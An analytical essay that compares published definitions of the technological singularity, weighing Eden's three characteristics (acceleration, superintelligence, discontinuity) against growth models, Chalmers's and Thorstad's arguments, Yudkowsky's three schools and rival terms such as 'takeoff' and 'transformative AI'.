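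His main evidence for the proportionality thesis is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person could design nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer. The objection seems right, because one early success can't establish whether the thesis would hold for 49 generations of machines.

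In his reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers writes that the success of his argument may depend largely on this thesis, and that he is mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott came closest, objecting that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answers that he defined each increase as at least δ, so the increases can't shrink in that way. This is correct, but McDermott's doubt then applies to the premise that an increase of δ is always possible.

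Chalmers also repeats a teacher's parody of Good's argument. Suppose we train a superteacher, who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Few people would expect one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because human brains limit how far pupils can improve. AI design may well differ from teaching in both respects, but Good's argument has the same form as the parody, so its defenders need evidence about AI design.

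### Are the returns to AI research high enough?

Economists have a measurable counterpart to the proportionality thesis. The philosopher Toby Ord explains the standard model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then:

dA/dt = kL^λ A^(1−β)

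- k is a constant that sets the pace.
- λ shows how well research labour adds up. Twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast only if λ is 1, and λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work.
- β shows how quickly new ideas become harder to find as A rises.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling A doubles the labour available, so L is proportional to A. Substituting A for L gives the growth equation with φ = 1 + λ − β, so relative growth speeds up if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6, for example, φ is 1.1 when β is 0.5 and 0.9 when β is 0.7, so a fairly small error in either estimate can change whether relative growth is predicted to speed up or slow down.

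*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews estimates of the ratio λ/β for software research in general, because good data on frontier AI research are hard to get. It finds that the returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, roughly estimate how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration. They define this as AI being able to keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. They calculate that AI research would have to become at least 15% more productive with each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The feedback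 therefore has about three-fifths of the strength it needs, though it seems to be getting stronger. The researchers describe the data and the model as very uncertain.

Feedback below this threshold can still speed up progress considerably. In the simplest version of the model, feedback at three-fifths of the required strength eventually makes progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be from growth in outside inputs alone, because 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. AI progress could accelerate for years as the feedback grew stronger, without the acceleration ever becoming self-sustaining.

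Cunningham and colleagues deny that full automation is enough to change everything, though Good might have argued that it is. In their view, ideas may still get harder to find and some step may hold up the rest. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that need equal amounts of computing. If AI makes one a thousand times more efficient but can't improve the other, the total computing needed falls by only about half. They expect "growth spurts" that end when AI has exhausted the parts of the work it is good at improving.

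*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that an explosion driven by software alone is possible. But it defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. A single lasting tenfold speed-up would meet that definition even if no further acceleration followed, since a year's progress would take about five weeks. Someone could therefore expect an explosion in this sense and also accept that the self-improvement loop is too weak to sustain itself.

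A strong loop might not lead to superintelligence either. Ord points out that the standard model describes an "efficiency explosion", in which AI does more and more work with the same computers but need not become more intelligent. He considers this a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on raising AI's intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that the rest of the economy needs. Improvements to algorithms are often easy to check, so AI might improve quickly at that work and slowly elsewhere. Chalmers had already argued in 2010 that an ability that improves itself, such as programming, matters to the rest of us only if other abilities improve along with it, and he thought wisdom might not.

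### Cases with some of the characteristics but not others

If any of these causal links can fail, the three characteristics can come apart. Each combination has at least one example, real or imagined.

| Case | Acceleration | Superintelligence | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population up to 1970 | Yes | No | No |
| A steady rise in human intelligence over thousands of years | No | Yes | No |
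| A nuclear war that destroys civilisation | No | No | Yes |
| Chaisson's account of cosmic evolution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Taagepera's population model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linear takeover | No | Yes, but late | Yes |
| Good's intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chaisson's position is consistent, so acceleration and superintelligence don't imply a discontinuity in every sense of the word. But he denies a discontinuity only on the cosmic scale. Eden reports that he expects superintelligence as "the next evolutionary leap forward beyond sentient beings", and doesn't suggest that Chaisson expects it to leave human affairs unchanged.

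A clearer case of superintelligence without a break comes from a dispute between Hanson and Chalmers. Hanson observed that IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect) and that culture develops too, so superintelligence would come eventually without AI. Chalmers replied that three points a decade is only 90 points in 300 years, which would give us AI+ levels at best. That is a good answer for a timescale of centuries. But if the scores reflect real gains and the rise could continue for several thousand years, people would become far more intelligent than anyone alive now, with no acceleration and no break that any generation would notice.

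In Sandberg's "linear takeover" model, machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. He quotes Vinge's answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans: "Yes, but only briefly". The change would seem sudden even though the rate is constant. Suppose a mouse scores 0 on an intelligence scale, an average adult 95 and the most intelligent person 100. A machine that starts at 0 and gains a point a year would take 95 years to catch up with the average adult, then pass everyone else about five years later.

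On the same scale, superintelligence in Chalmers's sense begins at 200, because it must be as far above the best human as the best human is above a mouse. The machine reaches that level a century after overtaking humans. Linear takeover can therefore be a sudden break in human history, even though the minds that cause it are only slightly superhuman. It would not fit the causal chain, both because nothing accelerated and because superintelligence came too late to cause the break.

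Population models can show acceleration and a discontinuity without any new kind of mind. Taagepera's model, which Sandberg describes, links population to technology and to resources that can run out. At first, population grows hyperbolically. If resources run out, it levels off and probably falls. If people learn to recycle in time, hyperbolic growth lasts longer, and if population becomes large while resources remain, growth becomes doubly exponential. Population never becomes infinite, but its growth can switch very quickly from one pattern to another. A sudden end to growth because resources had run out would surely count as a discontinuity in human history. The actual slowdown after 1970 was gradual, so world population is an example of acceleration alone.

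### A thousandfold increase

The growth equation helps separate the characteristics more exactly. Suppose that machine intelligence X can be measured on a scale with a true zero, that X is 1 today, and that g is 0.1 a year. Suppose also that superintelligence begins at 1,000, the top of Loosemore and Goertzel's range, and that people start to notice large changes in their lives when X reaches 10.

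| φ | Years until X is 10 | Years until X is 1,000 | Years from 10 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 9,990 | 9,900 |
| ½ | 43 | 612 | 569 |
| 1 | 23 | 69 | 46 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

Superintelligence arrives in all four cases, even when φ is 0 and nothing accelerates. When φ is ½, absolute growth speeds up but relative growth slows. The climb from 10 to 1,000 takes 569 years, long enough for each generation to get used to its own share of the change, so there is no discontinuity by the standard of a human lifetime. When φ is 1, the climb takes 46 years, within Eden's "decades". This case has all three characteristics if absolute growth only has to speed up, but it lacks acceleration if the relative growth rate has to rise. On that stricter reading, all three are present only when φ is 2.

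In this example, superintelligence arrives whatever the value of φ, but φ greatly affects whether its arrival is a break. Speed alone can have the same effect. If we keep φ at ½ and raise g from 0.1 to 10, everything happens a hundred times faster and the climb takes less than six years. People would then live through the whole change as adults, even though the relative growth rate would be falling throughout.

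The row for φ = 2 also assumes that each improvement takes effect at once. Ord argues that real feedback loops have a *generation time*, the time needed to design, train and deploy the next system. Suppose the machines improve once a year, and each improvement adds 0.1X² to X. After ten years X is about 6, whereas the continuous curve would have reached infinity. X passes 1,000 in the fifteenth year, when a single improvement takes it from about 400 to more than 16,000, but it remains finite at every date.

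Ord proves that a finite-time singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could make generation times arbitrarily short. If he is right, an infinite value is very unlikely, but acceleration, superintelligence and a break in human history still occur in this example, five years later than under the continuous formula.

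### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a Machine Intelligence Research Institute post (MIRI, 2007), Yudkowsky sorts singularity writers into three schools. For each school, he distinguishes a modest core claim from a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
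| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | That future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion | More intelligent minds can use their intelligence to become more intelligent still | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges upwards until it hits physical limits |

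Yudkowsky's three schools of thought about the Singularity correspond roughly to Eden's acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. According to Yudkowsky, the schools' core claims support each other, but their strong claims tend to contradict each other.

The core claims are compatible, but they don't support each other equally. Accelerating Change and Intelligence Explosion support each other, because faster technological change would bring forward the tools for improving minds, and better minds would speed up technology. Event Horizon gives little support to either, because a few superhuman minds could make the future very strange without improving themselves or speeding anything up. Past acceleration may be weak evidence for an intelligence explosion. In Kremer's model, technology advanced faster because there were more people, and nobody had to become more intelligent.

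Yudkowsky illustrates the conflict between the strong claims with a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law past the arrival of minds smarter than ours. The forecast contradicts Event Horizon, which holds that the future after that point is unpredictable, and Intelligence Explosion, which expects much faster progress from then on. Those two schools also contradict each other, though he doesn't spell this out, because one calls the future absolutely unpredictable and the other predicts that intelligence will surge to its physical limits.

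These conflicts mostly concern what happens after smarter minds exist. A forecaster could use an exponential curve to date human-level AI and still decline to predict anything about the years beyond it. An intelligence explosion could also follow a smooth curve, since a hyperbola is smooth until it reaches infinity, but it rules out the old exponential simply continuing.

Yudkowsky is largely right, and his distinction matters for Eden's formula because nobody can consistently accept all three characteristics in their strongest forms. The formula makes sense if acceleration doesn't have to follow a known exponential curve and a discontinuity doesn't have to make all prediction impossible.

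### Does growth have to last?

Thorstad's three components are a quantity, its accelerated growth and the discontinuity that results. In the version he examines, machine intelligence has to keep growing until the machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than we are and control our destiny. Superintelligence is therefore the result of the growth rather than a separate condition, as it is in Eden's formula. Because Thorstad includes this causal chain in the hypothesis, an objection to the growth is an objection to the whole hypothesis.

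Thorstad objects that rapid growth is common but seldom lasts. World population grew very rapidly from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but that is only a factor of 2.5, and the singularity hypothesis requires a factor of hundreds or thousands. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish that remain are the hardest to catch. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks limit growth further. If we made nine-tenths of a program's steps instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, it would run only ten times faster.

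He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power led to only linear gains in performance. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they seem, because their rating system, Elo, is logarithmic: every 400-point gain multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds, so whether the gain counts as linear depends on whether we measure skill by rating or by odds. This objection doesn't apply to the other tasks, which aren't scored by Elo.

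Growth sometimes continues over many orders of magnitude. By Thorstad's own figures, the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase of more than seven orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that absolute acceleration can last, but because the growth was exponential, not hyperbolic, it is no evidence that a relative growth rate can keep rising. Even sustaining exponential growth took enormous increases in research effort.

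Years before Thorstad's paper, Chalmers had already said that his argument needs the proportionality thesis to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. That removes any worry about infinity, but 49 successive gains of 10% would still be remarkable, and Thorstad could fairly ask for evidence of them.

Ord notes that a hyperbola can describe the early part of a process very well even if the process later levels off, which answers another part of the objection. Because a hyperbola climbs so steeply near the end, it might fit for only a short time and still cover a huge range of ability. In the example with φ at 2, intelligence grows a hundredfold in the last year. But some bottlenecks take time to remove. If a chip factory takes three years to build and the curve requires its chips within one, growth will fall below the curve.

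If Thorstad is right about growth, acceleration would not lead to superintelligence, but superintelligence could still arrive slowly, as it does in the example with φ at ½. A break in history could also still happen if machines only a little more capable than us were enough to cause one. Thorstad assumes it would take minds orders of magnitude beyond ours. Sandberg's remark, quoted by Eden, about the "tiny increment" that separated us from the other apes suggests it might take much less. In that case, growth would not have to last very long.

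## Where do published definitions differ, and do they all fit the three characteristics?

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* lists different components of a singularity from those in Eden's formula, although Thorstad took his list from a definition that Eden helped write. Eden claims that all careful accounts share his three characteristics, but this difference shows that the claim needs to be checked against published definitions.

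### Nine meanings of one word

These are the nine meanings that Sandberg found, with people he associates with each.

- Accelerating change, for Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart. Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
- Self-improving technology, for the computer scientist Gary Flake. Better technology makes it quicker to develop still better technology.
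- An intelligence explosion, for Good and Yudkowsky. Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop.
- The emergence of superintelligence, for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- A prediction horizon, for Vinge. Either rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict.
- A phase transition, for the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the cyberneticists Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen. Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation.
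- A complexity disaster, for Sornette and the physicist Geoffrey West. Growing interconnection brings rising payoffs and rising instability, until a crisis changes how the whole system behaves.
- An inflexion point, for Modis and for the FAQ of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group. Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and starts slowing down.
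- Infinite progress, for almost nobody. A possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory has a collapsing universe reach an infinite store of information at its very end.

In Turchin's version of the phase transition, separate systems become parts of a larger one that coordinates them. Single cells did this when they formed multicellular bodies, in which they specialised and came to depend on the whole. A future transition might turn some or all of humanity into a superorganism. Heylighen adds acceleration, using a population model that, like Kremer's, gives hyperbolic growth. He interprets the slowdown in population growth in the 1970s as a switch to having fewer children and investing more in each. On that reading, the slowdown doesn't refute the model.

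Sandberg sees three main groups among the nine definitions: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. These nearly match Eden's three characteristics and Yudkowsky's three schools. But Sandberg lists them as alternatives, so a writer who means any one of them is using the word in an established sense, whereas Eden joins them with plus signs, so a writer has to mean all three. Sandberg warns that people often conflate elements that "likely (but not necessarily) occur in parallel".

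He also makes three distinctions that apply to any of the nine meanings. A singularity can be local, if one machine or a small group pulls ahead, or global, if the whole economy changes. It can be fast or slow, on timescales ranging from computer operations to history. The word can also refer to a point in time or to the process around it.

The first distinction matters in practice. AISafety.info describes a debate in which Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected very fast change eventually, but Yudkowsky expected it to come suddenly from local self-improvement, while Hanson expected it to be more gradual and widely spread. The start of Hanson's singularity would show up in world economic statistics, but the start of Yudkowsky's might not. Eden and colleagues allowed for both points and processes in 2012 by writing "an event or phase". The 2016 formula leaves all three matters open, which is probably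 sensible in a general definition.

### Other definitions, from 2010 to 2026

Chalmers separates three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence both go to infinity. He uses a moderate sense, which he considers the core of the term: an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not the machines also get faster or anything becomes infinite. In his later reply to commentators, he defines this as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones.

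Kendiukhov distinguishes two senses of "singularity." The strong singularity, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time, is close to Chalmers's strict sense. The weak singularity happens when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. Kendiukhov notes that the growth leading up to it may be linear or even slower.

The futurist David Wood gives a definition with four elements in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*:

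1. There is an unprecedented, radical discontinuity in human history.
2. The emergence of AIs that are comprehensively more intelligent than humans triggers it.
3. Once the change starts, it takes a decade at most.
4. Its outcomes are practically impossible to foresee.

Wood draws the fourth element from an 1873 essay by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote about "singular points" where a cause too small to notice decides something large. One of Maxwell's examples is a rock that frost loosens on a mountainside. If the rock sits on a ridge between two valleys, we can be sure it will fall a long way, but we can't know which valley it will land in.

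Wood also reviews some rival uses of the word. At Singularity University, it roughly means the disruption that follows when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film, so many singularities have already happened under this definition.

Two definitions from 2025 differ on whether the singularity must involve AI. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, defines it as a period of greatly accelerated technological advance that brings major breakthroughs in very quick succession and fundamentally changes the human condition within a timeframe relevant to one person's life. Erden expects AI to drive this but leaves AI out of the definition. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the singularity as the sharp turn that follows superintelligent AI, after which AI's development is hard to predict and out of human control. The condition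 about control is unusual. Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile, and if it and its successors stayed docile, there would be no singularity in this sense.

In mathematical work, "singularity" can have a much less demanding meaning. Ord uses it only for a vertical asymptote in a model, the date when the curve becomes infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) studies how uncertain such a date is in a model of AI research. It also calls von Foerster's date for an infinite population a singularity, although his formula involves no new kind of mind.

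Popular collections are the least strict. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, includes passages by the novelist Samuel Butler and the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, that don't contain the word "singularity", and leaves the seventeenth definition to the reader. Some entries are informative, though. Michael Anissimov, who worked at the Singularity Institute, restricts the term to a greater-than-human intelligence that accelerates progress, and explicitly excludes progress driven by humans. Smart offers three conditions, any of which could come first. Technology must develop autonomously, surpass people in mental complexity, or improve itself in what seems to us an instant. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, requires the next five minutes to bring more change than the last million years, which would take a pace about 100 billion times the average over those years.

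### How the definitions compare

In the table, "required" means the definition states the characteristic. "Implied" means the definition doesn't state it, but nothing could meet the definition without it. "Absent" means something could meet the definition without it, whatever the definition's author expects to happen. To give Eden the benefit of the doubt, the table treats rising absolute growth as acceleration, and a break in a formula, a trend, human history or predictability as discontinuity.

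| Definition | Associated with | Superintelligence | Acceleration | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil, Smart | Absent | Required | Absent |
| Self-improving technology | Flake | Absent | Required | Absent |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Required | Implied | Implied |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | Required | Absent | Absent |
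| Prediction horizon | Vinge | Absent | Absent | Required |
| Phase transition | Teilhard, Turchin, Heylighen | Absent | Absent | Required |
| Complexity disaster | Sornette, West | Absent | Required | Required |
| Inflexion point | Extropians, Modis | Absent | Required | Absent |
| Infinite progress | Tipler | Absent | Implied | Required |
| Loose sense | Chalmers | Absent | Required | Required |
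| Core sense | Chalmers | Required | Absent | Implied |
| Very strict sense | Chalmers | Implied | Implied | Required |
| Weak singularity | Kendiukhov | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Strong singularity | Kendiukhov | Implied | Implied | Required |
| Four elements | Wood | Required | Absent | Required |
| Growth above 20% a year | Nordhaus | Absent | Implied | Absent |
| Change of growth mode | Hanson | Absent | Required | Required |
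| Event or phase (2012) | Eden and colleagues | Absent | Required | Required |
| Shift within a lifetime | Erden | Absent | Required | Required |
| Sharp turn after superintelligent AI | *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | Required | Absent | Required |
| Vertical asymptote | Ord | Absent | Implied | Required |

No definition in the table explicitly includes all three characteristics. Three include them all if implied ones count: the intelligence explosion, Chalmers's very strict sense and Kendiukhov's strong singularity. Discontinuity is the most common, in 15 of the 21 definitions, and 14 include acceleration. Only 7 include superintelligence, although Eden says it underlies every singularity scenario. These counts depend on which definitions are chosen, and a table with fewer definitions from economists and mathematicians would fit Eden's claim better.

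Several of the marks are open to dispute. Chalmers and Wood both describe rapid change, but rapid change does not have to accelerate. It can start suddenly and then proceed at a constant speed, as it would if Chalmers's machines improved in equal steps. One could argue that rapid change still implies acceleration because it must be faster than whatever came before it. But if a single change of pace counted as acceleration, almost any sudden break would include it, and acceleration would add very little to discontinuity.

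The marks for superintelligence depend on how far a mind has to exceed ours. The Singularity Institute wrote of "smarter-than-human intelligence", which a machine slightly cleverer than us would satisfy. A literal reading would therefore change the Institute's mark to "absent", and Kendiukhov's weak singularity gets "absent" for the same reason. His strong singularity gets "implied" on the assumption that the quantity going to infinity is intelligence across virtually all domains. If it is only processor speed, which he uses as an illustration, the mark should be "absent".

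Some of Sandberg's categories leave out parts of the definitions given by the people he places in them. The table marks superintelligence as absent from his "prediction horizon" category because rapid change alone can produce such a horizon, but Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the singularity. Under Kurzweil's definition, technology transforms human life irreversibly, which is a discontinuity, but the "accelerating change" category doesn't require one.

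Erden's definition requires a fundamental shift in the human condition, yet Erden insists that the singularity would continue a rise in complexity under way since evolution began. As with Chaisson, whether this is a discontinuity depends on the timescale. It counts as one in the table because it would be a break in human history.

Eden would probably dispute the mark for his 2012 definition, since he says it implied superintelligence. But the definition traces the singularity to disruptive technologies such as AI, genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, and any of these might radically change civilisation without producing a superior mind.

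### Slowing growth, complexity crises and economic singularities

The inflexion-point definition is the strangest of the nine, because it places the singularity just before progress starts to slow. Sandberg gives this equation for the growth of knowledge:

dX/dt = r(K − X)X

X is what people know, K is everything there is to know, and r is a constant. Absolute growth rises until X is half of K, then falls. Relative growth, r(K − X), falls from the start. So this curve accelerates only in the weaker of the two senses, and only up to the singularity.

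Whether it includes a discontinuity depends on how fast knowledge grows. If knowledge grows by 10% a year at the start, it takes 44 years to go from a tenth of its limit to nine-tenths, which could well be a break in human history. At 2% a year, the same rise takes 220 years. Nothing special happens at the inflexion point in either case, because progress is almost the same just before and just after it.

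The Extropians defined the singularity as the time when technological development is at its fastest. In his Machine Intelligence Research Institute post, Yudkowsky objects that this definition lacks separate premises and conclusions, and he asks what makes that time interesting apart from its definition. The definition does have one testable consequence, that progress will be slower afterwards, but this contradicts what most people who use the word expect.

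The inflexion-point meaning can be confusing. Modis's curve puts the present about halfway up, so in this sense the singularity is happening around now. Yet his chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* is called "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", which must refer to another meaning, presumably Kurzweil's continuing acceleration. Eden could fairly say that the inflexion-point definition isn't a rival account of the event he has in mind, since on that definition the event never comes.

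The complexity disaster is harder to dismiss. *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (Sandberg, 2011) summarises a model of cities, which use resources to maintain what they have and to build more. Economies of scale push growth towards infinity at a finite date, but resources run out first. Innovation can overcome the shortage, but growth then leads to the next crisis sooner than before.

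Suppose that φ is 2 in the growth equation, that the equation reaches infinity in ten years, and that a city runs short each time it has grown tenfold. The first crisis comes after 9 years, the second less than 11 months later, and the third 33 days after that. By the tenth year, no finite pace of innovation would be enough.

This account includes acceleration and a discontinuity, but it doesn't require anyone to be more intelligent than a present-day engineer. Eden might reply that it concerns cities rather than technology in general, but Sandberg thinks the same structure applies to other economic systems with increasing returns.

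Economic definitions don't require superintelligence either. Sandberg concludes from his survey that growth would probably become extremely rapid if people could copy minds cheaply. If a firm could run software copies of a competent engineer for less than an engineer's salary, the workforce could grow as fast as people could build computers. The economy might then pass Nordhaus's threshold of 20% growth a year even if no copy were cleverer than the original. His definition would apply whether or not the copies together counted as a collective superintelligence.

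Nordhaus's threshold doesn't guarantee a discontinuity. If the growth rate rose by a tenth of a percentage point each year, it would take 170 years to go from 3% to 20%. A small economy can also pass the threshold for ordinary reasons. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022, soon after it began producing oil. Nordhaus tested American data and presumably had large economies in mind, but his definition concerns how fast output grows, not what causes the growth.

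Hanson is probably the hardest case to fit to the three characteristics. Eden himself names him among the writers who developed the modern sense of the term, yet none of Hanson's singularities, past or future, requires a mind smarter than ours.

### Does "careful" make the claim circular?

Eden's claim is much easier to defend because he made it about expositions, which contain more than definitions. Chalmers's definition doesn't require acceleration, but in his argument each generation of machines improves in proportion to the last, so intelligence grows exponentially. Wood describes feedback cycles in which better computers help people design better ones. Kurzweil expects superhuman minds. All three predict everything in Eden's formula, even though each leaves part of it out of his own definition.

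Even when read in full, the accounts of Hanson, Nordhaus and the complexity disaster don't fit all three characteristics. They are careful by any ordinary standard, and Nordhaus's tests are more careful than most writing on the singularity, so Eden couldn't reasonably dismiss them as careless. If "careful" instead means "includes superintelligence", the claim that all careful accounts share the three characteristics is circular.

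Eden could also object that Nordhaus describes an economic singularity and not a technological one. But he would need a reason other than the missing superintelligence to call it non-technological, and such a reason is hard to find because Nordhaus's singularity comes from rapid improvement in computers.

A better defence is that the formula is a proposal for how people should use the word. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Critics could not refute it by pointing out that textbooks called Pluto a planet, so they had to argue that it was less useful than the old one. Eden's restatement on the website of *Singularity Hypotheses*, *the technological singularity definition* (2016), gives this reading some support. Eden starts from the worry that a term with so many conflicting senses may be meaningless, which a proposal to use the word in one sense would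 address. But he then presents the three characteristics as the conclusion of an analysis conducted since 2007, which makes them a finding rather than a proposal.

Counterexamples from usage don't refute the formula if it is treated as a proposal, but it can still be a bad proposal. Economists would lose little if they had to say "growth explosion" instead of "singularity". Excluding a linear takeover, in which machines overtake us at a constant rate, would be a more serious loss, because many of Vinge's readers would surely call that a singularity.

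*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) proposes dividing the term instead, reserving "social singularity" for a social discontinuity that people bring about because they expect a technological one. For example, governments that believed superintelligence was close might take drastic action years before anyone could build it, and might even prevent its development. Such an event would be a discontinuity without acceleration or superintelligence, so a separate name seems useful.

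### Is belief in the singularity religious?

Some critics object more to the people who believe in the singularity than to its definitions. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, classify the grounds for believing in things that are "at once weighty and unseen". They find neither rationalist nor empirical evidence for a singularity and conclude that believers are fideists, meaning that they rely on faith, but they don't claim that the singularity won't happen. Fideism has had serious defenders in religion, such as Kierkegaard, but the Bringsjords doubt that it deserves a hearing in science or engineering. They later developed the argument with Paul Bello in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*.

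This criticism concerns reasons for belief, so it would not count against Eden's formula even if it were right. A critic could use the formula to state exactly what believers have no reason to expect. The criticism also seems too strong, because Chalmers had published an argument with numbered premises the year before, and someone who accepts weak premises is reasoning badly rather than relying on faith.

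Eden also lists the philosopher Diane Proudfoot among those who view the singularity as a religious idea. Kurzweil invites the comparison by predicting that we will convert much of the matter in the universe into a medium for computing, which he describes as infusing the universe with spirit. Even Ord, who takes intelligence explosions seriously enough to model them, finds "an almost mystical undertone" in the way futurists use the word "singularity".

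By 2007 the accusation was familiar enough for Yudkowsky to parody it as the "dreaded fourth meaning" of the singularity, in which crazy nerds await "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing". A clear definition would at least answer the charge of vagueness.

Eden answers that critics often attack a popular image of the singularity, which he calls a meme. In *The Terminator* a malevolent machine sends robots to gun people down, and in *The Matrix* machines farm human bodies for electricity. He says that nearly all serious authors reject such plots and worry instead about machines that are as indifferent to us as we are to an anthill in the path of a new motorway.

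This is a good reply to journalists who illustrate their articles with pictures of Arnold Schwarzenegger, but not to the Bringsjords or Proudfoot, whose subjects don't come from films. The Bringsjords discuss belief in Good's intelligence explosion, and Proudfoot discusses the predictions of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

The discontinuity that Eden describes divides history into an old age and a new one, as apocalyptic religions do. This resemblance doesn't establish much, because any history of the world that treats the invention of farming as a turning point makes the same kind of division.

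### Substitutes for the word

Other writers avoid the word because it causes confusion. According to AISafety.info, people have used it inconsistently, and those who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) no longer use it much. Sandberg notes that some readers assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so dismiss the idea as physically impossible.

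"Intelligence explosion" is the most common replacement for "singularity". It refers to a mechanism, recursive self-improvement, so it leaves out superintelligence that arrives another way. AISafety.info reports that Yudkowsky now thinks human researchers' ordinary improvements to AI may produce large enough leaps to make recursive self-improvement unnecessary. The term also doesn't specify what happens to human life. Recent work such as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* uses it to mean years' worth of AI advances within months, which may not even require superintelligence.

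"Takeoff" describes how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. It leaves out enhanced humans, any acceleration before human-level AI, and the effects on everyone else. A takeoff can be continuous, with no jumps, and still become extremely fast, so the adjectives usually applied to it can also mislead. "FOOM" is roughly another word for a hard takeoff. The AI researcher Nate Soares's term "sharp left turn" is narrower, and refers to an AI system's abilities quickly extending to many new fields while its alignment does not.

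"Transformative AI" is defined by its consequences. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It excludes enhanced humans, and it requires neither acceleration nor superintelligence. Thousands of specialised systems could together transform the economy as thoroughly as steam power did, even if none of them were superintelligent. The term is useful to people who care mainly about AI's effects, but it covers a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which Eden's formula excludes.

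## Does "by mid-century" belong in the definition?

Eden makes his claim only about singularities due "by the mid-21st century". This excludes Nordhaus's economic singularity, which Nordhaus estimates will come in 2100 or later. The exclusion helps Eden, because Nordhaus's account is careful and doesn't require superintelligence, which made it a hard case for the claim. But the date limit arguably also excludes one of Eden's best examples, Chalmers, whom he names among the people who developed the term. Chalmers expects human-level AI within centuries, which allows for a singularity in 2200.

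The mid-century limit doesn't exclude every awkward case. Von Foerster's population formula reaches infinity in 2026, with no superintelligence involved. The limit is also a little vague, since Eden writes elsewhere of a singularity "by around 2045" and of superintelligent machines "within about four decades", which from 2016 means about 2056.

### Part of the concept, or a forecast about it?

The main reason to include the date in the definition is that it makes the singularity hypothesis testable. Anyone can check in 2051 whether a singularity happened by the end of 2050, but no amount of waiting can disprove the claim that one will happen someday.

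The date has to be a calendar year. Vinge mentions the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. Anyone can repeat "within thirty years" every year, so the deadline never arrives. Vinge added the years 2005 and 2030 to his forecast to avoid being "guilty of a relative-time ambiguity".

Much of the disagreement is also about the date. Many sceptics would accept that minds far beyond ours might exist in ten thousand years, but they doubt that anyone now alive will live to see one.

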